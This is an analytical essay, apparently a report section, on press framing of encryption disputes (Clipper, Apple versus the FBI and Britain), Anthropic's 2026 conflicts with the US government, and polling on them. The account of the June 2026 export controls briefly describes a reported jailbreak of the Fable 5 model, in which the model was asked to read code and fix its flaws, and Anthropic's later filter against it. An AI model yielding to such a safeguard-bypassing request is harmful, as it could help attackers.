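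Critics were a more varied group. Engineers said that any means of government access would make a system less secure, companies worried about costs and foreign competition, and libertarians distrusted the state. The economic argument had almost disappeared by 2016. Apple and its supporters talked instead about hackers and data theft, which had become familiar problems since 1993. Apple argued that software made for the FBI could leak and endanger every iPhone. Cook also appealed to national identity, telling ABC News, "This is not who we are".

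Officials combined the obedience frame with the national-security frame in both disputes. Critics relied on the civil-liberties frame throughout, but by 2016 they also used their own version of the national-security frame, in which weak encryption was the threat.

Schulze's finding that the official case was stable applies mainly to how officials described the threat. In 1993 the government was also promoting a product, so it argued that Clipper was superior and would even enhance privacy. The FBI had no product to promote in 2016, and those arguments disappeared. Part of the contrast between a uniform government and diverse critics may also come from who was speaking, since a few agencies that coordinate their statements will repeat themselves more than a loose alliance of companies, cryptographers and activists.

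Schulze's counts measure the wider public debate as well as press coverage. His documents include news articles, official statements, congressional hearings and some scientific literature, and he does not give separate totals for each type. For example, the claim that Clipper was better than its competitors appeared 22 times, but it was especially prominent in White House briefing documents from the FBI and NSA, so the count does not show how often newspapers printed it.

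The numbers have other weaknesses. Snowball sampling favors documents that other documents cite, and the Apple set is almost twice as large as the Clipper set, so raw totals for the two disputes are not directly comparable. Schulze gives the same total of 25 for "backdoor" when he discusses both disputes together and when he discusses Apple alone, so it is unclear how much of that total comes from 1993. He reports no second coder, and he argues openly for strong encryption. He acknowledges that his findings cannot be generalized. Most of these problems are unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between 21 and 1 for economic damage, but they could explain one as small as 27 against 24.

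### What newspapers published

*Cryptic journalism* (Thorsen, 2016), which examined only news articles, gives a different picture of who gets to speak. It covers 1,249 articles mentioning encryption on the websites of the *Guardian* and the *New York Times* from June 2012 to June 2015, the year before and the two years after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed mass surveillance by the American and British intelligence agencies.

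Mentions of encryption rose sharply after the leaks. At first most appeared in articles about surveillance, but after about nine months more appeared in articles about security. Thorsen attributes the change partly to technology companies joining the discussion and partly to powerful officials who steered it toward national security. The counts are stronger evidence of the change than of its cause, since events also drove the coverage. Most of the articles about terrorism, for example, appeared in January 2015, after the attacks in Paris, when the British prime minister David Cameron criticized encryption.

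Companies were the main source in 26 percent of the *Guardian* articles and 13.2 percent of the *New York Times* articles. Campaign groups and other nongovernmental organizations were the main source in only 4.4 percent of the whole sample, and activists in 2.5 percent. About 40 percent of the articles cited a single source. Thorsen objects that this let Google, Apple, Microsoft and others deny that they had helped the NSA, often without challenge.

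This differs from Bennett's finding that government officials dominate the news, and from earlier research on surveillance coverage that Thorsen cites. But encryption appeared in the headlines of only 80 of the 1,249 articles. Many of the others concerned products or data breaches, for which a company is the obvious source. The proportions may be different when a government and a company are openly fighting, because reporters can then quote officials too. The sample ends eight months before the order to Apple.

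Kubli (2025), in *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing*, assembled a set of articles that could fill this gap, 10,954 of them from US newspapers between 2000 and 2023. Kubli used it to test whether a language model can identify frames and did not publish how often each frame occurred. The test showed that frames are hard to identify. Two trained assistants sorted 600 paragraphs into eleven classes and agreed on only 56 percent. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, was 0.51. The classes included "Privacy", "Security", "Privacy vs. Security" and "National Security", and a paragraph about a locked phone could fit all four. The language model later matched the human labels 66 percent of the time, but Kubli had kept only the paragraphs on which the assistants agreed, which were presumably easier.

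*How did Americans Really Think About the Apple/FBI Dispute?* counted articles about the 2016 dispute, but its published results concern the articles' claims about public opinion.

Individual articles show how the two sides competed to define the case. A *Wall Street Journal* report of February 17, which the Connecticut Debate Association (2016) reprinted for a school debate, opened with Washington and Silicon Valley preparing for a "high-stakes legal battle" that each considered a "must-win". This is the strategy frame, and Reuters used nearly the same words about Anthropic ten years later. The report then noted that a White House spokesman had framed the fight as being about a single phone. Apple argued that it was about every phone, which was the most frequent argument in Schulze's count.

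The *Journal* also described a long fight over "security versus privacy". A month later, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Data debate hits home* said the trade-offs seemed stark because people had framed them around a simple question, whether Apple should help the FBI hack into a killer's phone. Both descriptions assume that more security means less privacy. Schulze disputes this because encryption also protects people from criminals and foreign spies. A reporter could quote Apple and the FBI at equal length and still favor the FBI's definition of the problem by asking how much privacy the country should give up for safety.

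*Terms of public service* (2019) found a similar habit in coverage of mobile apps between 2013 and 2016. Articles emphasized privacy trade-offs over privacy rights, and balanced users' powerlessness against the convenience of apps and the value of innovation. The articles were about companies that collect data, not governments that demand it, so they are indirect evidence about coverage of the Apple dispute, but they suggest that journalists already treated privacy as something people exchange for a benefit.

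### Editorials and the charge of marketing

Opinion pages mostly supported Apple. On February 19, three days after the order, Elmer-DeWitt (2016), in *Newspaper Editorials Back Apple Over FBI 8 to 1*, listed eight editorials that supported the company and one, in *Newsday*, that supported the FBI. Two more, in the *Fresno Bee* and the *Charlotte Observer*, were undecided. Elmer-DeWitt called the list "a sampling" and did not explain how he chose it. Two of the eight came from student newspapers in Iowa, and without them the tally is six to one. The other six included editorials from the liberal editorial page of the *New York Times* and the conservative one of the *Wall Street Journal*.

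The papers' reasons were more varied than the score suggests. In the passages that Elmer-DeWitt quotes, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Daily Iowan* all warned that hackers, criminals or spies could exploit a weakness. The *Dallas Morning News* wrote about the rights of everyone else in America. The San Diego paper repeated a columnist's question about what would stop China or Iran from making the same request. *Newsday*, taking the other side, said the case showed an "overriding need to keep the nation safe". Both sides used the national-security frame, so a count of frames alone would have missed the papers' strong preference for Apple.

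The *Washington Post* defended Apple on commercial grounds, asking how far the government could reasonably go in harming companies' reputation for data security and therefore their business models. The Justice Department used Apple's commercial interest against it, arguing in a February 19 court filing that the company was refusing because of concern for its business model and brand marketing, not because it was unable to comply. Both descriptions were plausible because Apple had a commercial interest in keeping its customers' trust, and those customers also benefited from secure phones.

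The editorials do not fit a simple version of indexing, in which newspapers follow the government of the day. President Obama sided with law enforcement and called the companies' position "absolutist", yet most of the papers on the list opposed the FBI. But officials had never been united, and editorial writers who supported Apple were taking a position that also had support from people with senior government experience. Obama had earlier declined to seek a law on encryption, and Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, argued that America was safer with encryption nobody could break.

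In the fall of 2015, the *Washington Post* published internal correspondence in which an intelligence official complained that Congress was hostile but suggested that this "could turn in the event of a terrorist attack". The San Bernardino attack came a few months later. The correspondence is unusually direct evidence that a potential frame sponsor was thinking about timing, though it doesn't show that the FBI chose the San Bernardino case for its publicity value.

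### Britain's order to Apple

The argument resumed on February 7, 2025, when the *Washington Post* reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted accounts. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud backups and other stored data with keys that only the user holds. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that this kind of order, called a technical capability notice, requires a company to remain able to help when it receives a warrant, but does not itself authorize surveillance. The company may not reveal that the notice exists. Apple withdrew the setting from British users and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance.

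Taibbi's *Bipartisan US Coalition Finally Tells Europe, and the FBI, to Shove It* quotes the *Post*'s headline, "U.K. orders Apple to let it spy on users' encrypted accounts". By using the word "spy", the headline adopts the civil-liberties frame without attributing it to anyone. American officials soon promoted the same frame. President Trump compared the British demand to something "you hear about with China", and on August 19, 2025, his director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" that would have encroached on Americans' civil liberties.

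Gabbard's announcement was incomplete. The judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) describes how the *Financial Times* covered the dispute. On the day of Gabbard's post, the newspaper reported in its headline that Britain had "agreed to drop" the demand, but put those words in quotation marks and added "says US". On October 1 it reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. Readers who saw only Gabbard's post, which had more than three million views, would have thought the dispute was over.

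*Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new order covered only British users. Apple brought a second claim in July 2026. Another headline on the same article said that Britain had "cut the Americans out and tried again". In Schulze's documents, "backdoor" was the critics' favorite metaphor, but here a journalist used it as an ordinary description of the order. The government's preferred word, "capability", sounds much less alarming, though neither word is neutral.

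On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the notice existed. It did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and it expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Most headlines were about secrecy:

- Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, for the cybersecurity site The Record
- Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, for The Next Web
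- AppleInsider's *UK can't hide that it tried ordering Apple to allow access to user data* (2026)
- The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*

Campaign groups also stressed openness. Big Brother Watch (2026) called the ruling "a seismic judgment" for open justice, and Liberty, one of the groups that had sued, called it "a victory for transparency". Objections to secrecy belong partly to the civil-liberties frame, but they are a separate complaint, because someone could consider the notice a sensible measure against crime and still object that the government would not admit to it.

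The government's silence probably weakened its position in the press. For almost two years officials would not confirm or deny on the record that the notice existed, while American politicians discussed it openly and newspapers quoted unnamed British sources. Tim Stevens, a security researcher at King's College London, told Martin's publication that refusing to confirm or deny by default left the government unable to control the story.

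News reports affected the legal ruling in this case, mainly by disclosing a fact rather than framing it. The Home Secretary's witness said that ministers and officials had consistently refused to confirm or deny any notice. *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (Administrative Court Blog, 2026) describes how the judges contrasted this claim with repeated reports citing government sources. The government said it had looked for the sources and found none, but gave no details of the search.

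After the ruling, a government spokesperson finally made the case in public. The statement began with terrorists, child abusers and organized criminals, and compared online data to a home, a parcel or a car that a judge can allow the police to search. Officials made much the same argument in 1993. The statement ended by saying that such decisions should be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies", a point that was less prominent in Schulze's documents. This is the arrogance frame, and it closely resembles Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives".

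### Encryption and AI safeguards compared

| | Clipper | Apple and the FBI | Apple and Britain | Anthropic and the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government's demand | A chip whose keys the government could obtain | Software to help open one phone | Continued ability to decrypt cloud data | All lawful uses of Claude |
| Means of pressure | Voluntary standard | Court order | Secret legal notice | Contract terms and threatened penalties |
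| Main danger officials named | Drug traffickers and other criminals | Terrorists | Terrorists, child abusers and organized crime | A supplier that could restrict the military |

In 2016 the FBI described its demand as narrow, covering one phone under one warrant, and Apple replied that it would affect millions of people. The roles reversed in 2026, when the Pentagon made an open-ended demand and Anthropic stressed how narrow its two exceptions were. In each dispute, the side that claimed to want little had a reason to make the other look unreasonable. Apple's warning had some support, because the FBI's director testified that the bureau had around 600 other iPhones to unlock. The Pentagon similarly warned that two exceptions could cause many disputes over borderline cases.

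The obedience frame fits the Apple case better than the Anthropic case. A magistrate had ordered Apple to act, though Apple was entitled to contest the order and did so in court. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it was under no order to accept them and was turning down a contract clause, which suppliers may normally do. The word "defies" in a headline therefore means something different in each dispute, though a coder would probably put both headlines under the same frame.

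Apple also had stronger technical support. Cryptographers broadly agreed that nobody can build a weakness that only well-intentioned people can use, a claim outsiders can examine without having to trust Apple. There was less agreement about the practical effects. Critics said that serious criminals would switch to other products, while technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that they would not simply switch.

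Anthropic based its argument about weapons on a judgment about how reliable Claude was. Its objection to mass surveillance was mostly not technical, since the danger is that Claude would do the surveillance well. Journalists who treated Anthropic's red lines as a new version of Apple's encryption argument would have implied that the company had a technical consensus behind it, which it did not.

The industry was also less united in 2026 than it had been during Apple's dispute. Elmer-DeWitt wrote that Silicon Valley was slow to support Apple but that support then became nearly universal. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Reporters could therefore present Anthropic's refusal as one firm's choice, whereas Apple's had looked more like the industry's shared position.

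Critics accused both companies of acting out of self-interest. Landrith's claim that Anthropic had won a "branding coup" closely resembles the Justice Department's remark about Apple's marketing. Both companies stood to gain customers by refusing, but Anthropic also risked billions of dollars in revenue. A profit motive does not make an argument wrong, but it matters more in Anthropic's case because outsiders find it harder to check when Claude is reliable enough for a weapon than whether a weakness in encryption can leak.

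The biggest change between the Apple-FBI dispute and the 2026 dispute was in tone. Schulze found that Apple and the FBI acknowledged each other's good intentions and agreed that the country needed a public discussion. In 2026, Michael and Amodei each accused the other side of lying. Schulze describes no argument that the government was punishing Apple for its opinions. The retaliation frame became available in 2026 because the Pentagon blacklisted the company that had refused, instead of only seeking another supplier.

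## Coverage of export controls on chips and AI models

Export controls are laws that restrict who can receive or use a technology. In the United States, a company needs a license from the Commerce Department to send a controlled product to certain countries or buyers. Letting a foreign national use the technology inside the country can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export". Because these laws address foreign threats, journalists usually cover them as a conflict between countries, with the company as a seller that gains or loses a market. When the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026, journalists had to decide whether the story was still about foreign rivals or about a company and its own government.

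### Earlier studies of rivalry between countries

The most careful count covers the trade war between the United States and China, which was mainly about tariffs. Researchers sampled 1,872 news articles published between January 2013 and January 2020 in newspapers from China, the United States, Singapore and Ireland. Two coders recorded whether each article used an issue frame, which focuses on policies and possible solutions, the strategy frame, or both. They found the issue frame in 88.4 percent of articles, with no significant difference between countries. Use of the strategy frame varied much more, with an estimated probability of 74.3 percent in American articles, 63.7 percent in Singaporean ones, and 51.7 percent in both Irish and Chinese ones.

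The researchers had expected more strategy framing in countries with a freer press and in countries directly involved in the conflict. But the effect of involvement depended on press freedom. American newspapers used the frame more than those in Ireland, a democracy not directly involved, while Chinese newspapers used it less than those in Singapore, where one party also dominates. The researchers suggest that the Chinese press follows government instructions most closely when China itself is involved.

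There is only one country for each combination, though, so the American figure may simply reflect the habits of the two American newspapers in the sample, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The figure hardly changed between tariff increases and truces, which also suggests habit. Stories about who was winning the fight between Anthropic and the government therefore need no explanation specific to AI.

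Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A ‘New Arms Race’?*, studied rivalry over AI itself. They compared 3,055 texts from the *Washington Post* and Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, using manual coding and software that searched for listed words and the names of people, places and organizations. Both newspapers described AI as versatile and full of potential, but the *Washington Post* was more critical, while the *South China Morning Post* presented AI as a source of economic growth and global influence. Piper and Pearman later found a similar regional difference, but their sample includes both newspapers, so the two results are not fully independent.

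Other researchers analyzed 2,106 reports about Chinese digital technology that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* published from 2016 to 2023. Using counts and a close reading of the language, they concluded that "techno-nationalism", which treats a technology as an instrument of national power, had become more common. They also found double standards in how the United States applies market principles, though this finding relies more on interpretation than on counting.

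There is less evidence about coverage of chip controls. In UTS's *News media goes over the top*, Ayesha Jehangir, a researcher at an Australian university, criticized the "war framing" in coverage of President Biden's restrictions on chip sales to China. One of her three examples was the headline "Joe Biden crushes Xi Jinping's precious semiconductor ambitions". She argued that such coverage exaggerates a foreign threat, leaves out the Chinese side and helps governments justify military spending. But she chose the headlines to illustrate her argument and associated the style especially with partisan outlets, so her examples don't show how common the framing was.

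All this work predates the conflict over Claude, and none of it examines a government using these laws against a company from its own country.

### Nvidia and the H20 chip

Nvidia's 2025 dispute over the H20 falls between the two kinds of story, because an American company openly opposed a control aimed at China. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker AI chip, to comply with earlier limits on sales to Chinese customers. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a license for it, and Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. The administration changed its mind in July, and in August it agreed to license the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

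Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers and that America benefits when the world's developers depend on American technology. Supporters of the controls replied that exported chips would strengthen China's AI, including its military AI. Both sides used the national-security frame but called for opposite remedies, as Trump and Amodei did the following February.

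Nvidia's commercial interest was much easier to report than Anthropic's because Nvidia had put a figure on it. Journalists covering the H20 could state that interest in the first paragraph and still leave open whether Huang was right about China. Those who suspect that Anthropic's red lines are good marketing have to infer a motive, as Landrith did. After August, the government also had a financial interest, since it now stood to earn money from exports it had called a security risk.

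### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn him that people could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials.

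The two sides disagree about what happened next. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. A White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and had turned to export controls only when that failed. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, repeated the official's account in its report.

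Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Fortune (2026) reported that it required government approval before Anthropic could offer either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and that it warned of criminal and civil penalties. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

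Officials gave several reasons. David Sacks wrote on X that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), administration officials said that Anthropic had failed to honor a recent executive order on cybersecurity and had released Fable knowing it could be jailbroken. The White House also said that Anthropic had earlier given access to its Mythos model to an organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic replied that the organization was a global telecom company, and that Anthropic had revoked its access without any threat of export controls.

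Anthropic made its case the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It wrote that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. It argued that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the government's standard to all of them would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company objected that the government had acted without a transparent process laid down in law, but didn't deny that it should be able to block unsafe models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* pointed out that Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing only two days earlier.

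Anthropic has published more evidence on the technical question, though most of it is its own. The company acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable had found several software vulnerabilities for Amazon's researchers and had once written code showing how to exploit one. It reported that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had been shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

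Within three weeks Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, although it also blocked harmless requests more often. The speed of the repair is consistent with Anthropic's claim that the problem was small, but it also lends some support to the officials' complaint that the company could have acted sooner.

The legal position was less clear than in February, when Alan Rozenshtein called Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic "flatly illegal". His later assessment for the legal site Lawfare, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), was more cautious, and its headline material calls the legal authority "plausible" and the facts "murky". An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called it odd that Lutnick's letter restricted people from every country by citing a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and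 China. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented extension of technology-transfer laws to the mere use of a model.

### One order, several explanations

Reporters depended heavily on unnamed officials, whose accounts differed. The Verge's Tina Nguyen (2026) compared them in *Vibe-decoding the White House-Anthropic fight over Fable*. One source told the *New York Times* about Amazon's jailbreak, and another said that OpenAI's model could produce the same results. Semafor heard that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Axios heard that Anthropic did not know how to talk to the administration. The differences reminded Nguyen of Trump's first term, when rival White House factions leaked competing accounts to the press.

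That suspicion is reasonable, but the explanations can all be true. Officials who already distrusted Anthropic and worried about Chinese access might well have reacted more strongly to Amazon's call. The choice of source mattered for readers because each explanation framed the dispute differently.

| Headline | What it stresses | Closest frame |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, June 12 | The administration blocks foreign access to powerful AI | National-security |
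| RedState | The administration "slaps" controls on two models | None clearly |
| Semafor | Concern about Chinese access | National-security |
| Tom's Hardware | The firm "refused" to fix a flaw | Obedience |
| Fox Business | Anthropic's "recklessness" | Arrogance, loosely |
| Axios, June 15 | Personality clashes | Strategy |

RedState, a conservative site, reported the order without taking the government's side in its headline, *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), where "slaps" suggests some roughness. The national-security frame is clearest in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, which presented the dispute as the usual contest between countries.

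The framing of the dispute as a matter of obedience came from Sacks. The full headline of Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* put "refused" in quotation marks and included Anthropic's defense that the jailbreak "isn't serious". The word refers to an earlier request by phone, which Anthropic allegedly refused, though a source close to the company denied this. Anthropic obeyed the later legal order within hours.

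Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* likewise attributed its strongest word, "recklessness," to an official, and printed Anthropic's denials alongside his claims. The official said the company had told the administration that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic said there had been no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

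The article was less careful about the jailbreak. It stated as fact that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened "the full cyber abilities" of the more advanced model. Axios had reported only that the five companies called officials, and Anthropic maintained that nobody had unlocked those abilities. The article's claim probably helped the government's case more than the quoted insult did, because readers can discount an official's opinion of a company more easily than a reporter's statement of fact.

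The second Axios article went furthest in treating the dispute as a matter of manners. It attributed a worldwide shutdown to an "inability to communicate effectively" and ended with a source's suggestion that "an attitude fix" might be the remedy. The trade-war researchers would have classed this as strategy framing about individuals, which they found relatively more often in China and the United States than in countries outside the trade war. The article also reported the dispute over the jailbreak, but its headline alone gave readers no reason to ask whether Fable was dangerous.

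Unlike the February roundup, AllSides' *Anthropic Pulls Mythos 5 From Public After Government Restricts Use* (2026) contained only news reports, and most of the political difference disappeared. CNBC, which AllSides rates as leaning left, and the BBC, which it rates as center, both ran headlines about an upcoming meeting. The right-leaning Just the News reported that the models had shut down amid "national security" concerns, putting the government's reason in quotation marks that look skeptical. The comparison is tiny, but it suggests that February's selection exaggerated the gap between left and right by mixing types of article. AllSides' own headline is mistaken, because the public model was Fable and Mythos 5 was never available to the public.

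### Editorials in February and June

Opinion writers opposed the government in both months, but for different reasons. In February, the *Wall Street Journal*'s conservative editorial board accepted the Pentagon's premise but rejected its conduct. Raw Story's *'Needless display of brute punishment'* quotes the board as saying that the Pentagon was "within its rights" to drop Anthropic, and that a company cannot sell a missile and then haggle over targets. But the board called Trump's ban "brute government punishment". AlterNet's *'China wins'* took its title from the editorial's headline. Both sites lean left and have an obvious interest in conservative criticism of Trump. Both emphasized the board's attack on him, though Raw Story also quoted its concession to the Pentagon.

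Other February writers admired Anthropic more. In the *Washington Post*, Adam Lashinsky's column *Anthropic is fighting a battle the country needs* praised the company for standing up to unethical requests. In the *New York Times*, *Why Did Trump Go to War With Anthropic?* (Hennigan, 2026) accused the administration of demanding a blank check and called the confrontation its "latest war of choice". By contrast, The Patriot Post, a conservative digest, wrote that Amodei apparently wanted to be "the arbiter" of rules for AI, and argued that Hegseth saw the company's leaders, rather than its product, as the security risk. In this unusually frank version of the arrogance frame, the digest conceded much of what Anthropic would later argue in court.

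Coverage was less admiring in June. The *Washington Post* editorial *How not to defend against cyberthreats* (2026) argued that the order had taken a useful tool away from people who defend computer systems, while attackers could turn to competing models that were nearly as good. It accused the administration of abandoning its ten-day-old promise not to create a licensing regime, but also said that Anthropic had "done itself no favors" by hyping its models. The editorial disclosed that the *Post*'s owner, Jeff Bezos, is executive chairman of Amazon, whose warning had prompted the order.

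The economist Tyler Cowen, writing in The Free Press, warned that the order could cripple AI progress and disclosed that he sits on an Anthropic advisory board. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that export controls work only where there are physical goods to track. TechCrunch (2026) compared the order with the failed limits on exporting encryption in the 1990s. A reader could accept all of these arguments without thinking well of Anthropic.

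Coverage changed most outside the United States. Foreign newspapers had commented on the February dispute as an American quarrel, but in June their own readers lost access to a product. The story was again one of country against country, this time between allies. The Economist's *Donald Trump’s blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026) reported in its subheading that America's closest allies were "shellshocked". The Spectator's *America’s Anthropic blackout won’t make the world safer* (2026) described a researcher in London, a developer in Tokyo and a company in Berlin, all cut off at once. Reuters, whose news reports had been widely reprinted, also published a commentary, *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable*, which suggested that allies might take the episode as a warning about depending on the United States.

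### Which frames survived the reversal

The government said in February that Anthropic's limits on its own product were too strict, and in June that they were too weak. If outlets and officials had framed the disputes purely by the policy at stake, their framing should have changed as much as the government's argument did.

| | February | June |
|---|---|---|
| Government's complaint | Too many limits on military use | Too few safeguards against hacking |
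| Instrument | Supply-chain-risk designation | Export controls |
| Anthropic's response | Refused a contract term, then sued | Complied and negotiated |
| Officials' words about Anthropic | "Arrogance and betrayal", "duplicity" | "Recklessness", "overly confident" |
| Anthropic's words about the government's action | "Intimidation or punishment" | "A misunderstanding" |

Some frames did change. The civil-liberties frame almost disappeared, because nobody was asking to use Claude to watch Americans. Writers who opposed the government wrote instead about cyber defense, competition with China and the trust of allies. The government's new complaint, that a product was unsafe, resembled what regulators had said about Grok a few months earlier.

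Frames about the character of the two sides persisted. *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026) reproduces Hegseth's February post, which described Anthropic as a sanctimonious company that tried to "strong-arm" the military. In June, officials described the company as too sure of itself to listen. Sacks, who had spent months accusing Anthropic of "fear-mongering" about AI, now accused Amodei of not taking a danger seriously. The two accusations are compatible, since a company can exaggerate distant risks and neglect a present one, but Sacks blamed Anthropic in both cases.

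Anthropic's emphasis had also shifted in the direction that suited it. In February it stressed how badly its models could fail, and in June how little harm they could do once it had added safeguards. The claims do not contradict each other, because the first concerned weapons and the second hacking, but critics still noticed the tension. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quoted the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe you. The Takshashila researchers and the *Post*'s editorial board made the same argument.

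Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), a republished *Financial Times* article, found that 5 in every 1,000 words Anthropic used in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 for OpenAI. The count covered official statements, social media posts, and articles by each company or its chief executive. The difference is large enough that even considerable error in the method would not erase it. But the count combines "regulation" with "risk", so it does not distinguish a company that lobbies for a law from one that calls its product a weapon. It also does not show that the words caused the order. An administration official told Axios that the administration singled out Anthropic because no other company's models had reached the level of Mythos.

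Others continued to use the retaliation frame after Anthropic stopped. In February, Anthropic had accused the government of punishing it. In June, while it was preparing a public stock offering and its newest products were offline, the company spoke of a misunderstanding. Kahn reported that some observers saw another attempt at punishment, and The Spectator ran an article titled *Is the White House trying to hurt Anthropic?* (2026). An Australian column, *Trump’s war on Anthropic threatens America’s dominance of AI* (2026), described the order as part of a "war". Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and a White House official told Axios the same.

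The evidence for retaliation was weaker in June than in February. In February, Trump and Hegseth had condemned Anthropic's views in the same posts that announced its punishment. In June, the government was responding to a warning from another company, and it lifted the controls once Anthropic had changed its filter. Kahn reported that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser turned critic, wrote on X that he could not tell whether he was seeing legal warfare against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. Ball noted that the administration favored selling advanced chips to China while keeping Anthropic's models from Britain. That inconsistency is a good reason to doubt the stated policy, but it does not establish the motive.

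News reports could suggest a motive just by mentioning the two disputes together. The original Axios report said that the government now considered Anthropic too dangerous for its own use and for use by foreigners. That sentence is accurate, and it makes the government look either vindictive or confused without accusing it of anything.

### The return of the models

The Commerce Department let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrew the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Headlines differed over who had conceded.

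Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* ended its headline with "after Anthropic works with government", which used the obedience frame to present cooperation as leading to a good outcome. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* credited the additional safeguards in its first sentence. Bove (2026) used the strategy frame in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calling the result a "fragile truce".

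In the full headline of *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, on the technology site Wccftech, Zafar (2026) said the Commerce Department had "never explained" its controls. According to the summary below it, the restrictions began after the Pentagon had flagged Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and the company still did not know why. Lutnick's letter had given no specific reason, but Anthropic's announcement, published the day before Zafar's article, traced the order to Amazon's report and described at length how the company had fixed the problem.

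## Opinion polls and how the press reports them

Pollsters have to describe a dispute before they can ask about it, so their questions frame it just as news articles do. In February 2016, days after the magistrate's order to Apple, two nearly simultaneous national polls about it produced opposite results. Ten years later, the results of polls on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic differed even more.

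### Two polls about one iPhone

More respondents sided with the FBI than with Apple in Pew Research Center's *February 18-21, 2016 Omnibus Final Topline* (2016), but more sided with Apple in Ipsos' *Apple and the FBI Topline* (2016), which the news agency Reuters commissioned.

| | Pew Research Center | Reuters/Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and method | February 18–21, telephone | February 19–23, online |
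| People who answered | 1,002 | 1,284 |
| Description of the case | "a federal court ordering Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone" that a suspect in "terrorist attacks" had used | "Apple is opposing a court order to unlock a smart phone" that one of "the shooters" had used |
| The FBI's argument | Access is "an important part of their ongoing investigation" | None |
| Apple's argument | Unlocking "could compromise the security of other users' information" | Apple would be "forced to help the government in future cases", "opening the door for hackers" |
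| Question | Whether Apple "should unlock the iPhone" or "should NOT unlock the iPhone" | "Do you agree or disagree with Apple's decision to oppose the court order?" |
| For the FBI | 51% | 35% |
| For Apple | 38% | 46% |
| Don't know | 11% | 20% |

Pew found a 13-point margin for the FBI (51% to 38%), while Reuters/Ipsos found an 11-point margin for Apple (46% to 35%), a swing of 24 points. Chance would rarely produce a swing of more than about ten points between samples of this size. The FBI's share was 16 points lower in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, but only about half of that difference went to Apple, and the rest went to "don't know". The swing therefore does not mean that a quarter of Americans would have changed sides if they had heard the other question.

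The way pollsters reach people probably explains some of the extra "don't know" answers. Pew's interviewers recorded that answer only when someone volunteered it, whereas online forms usually list it as an option.

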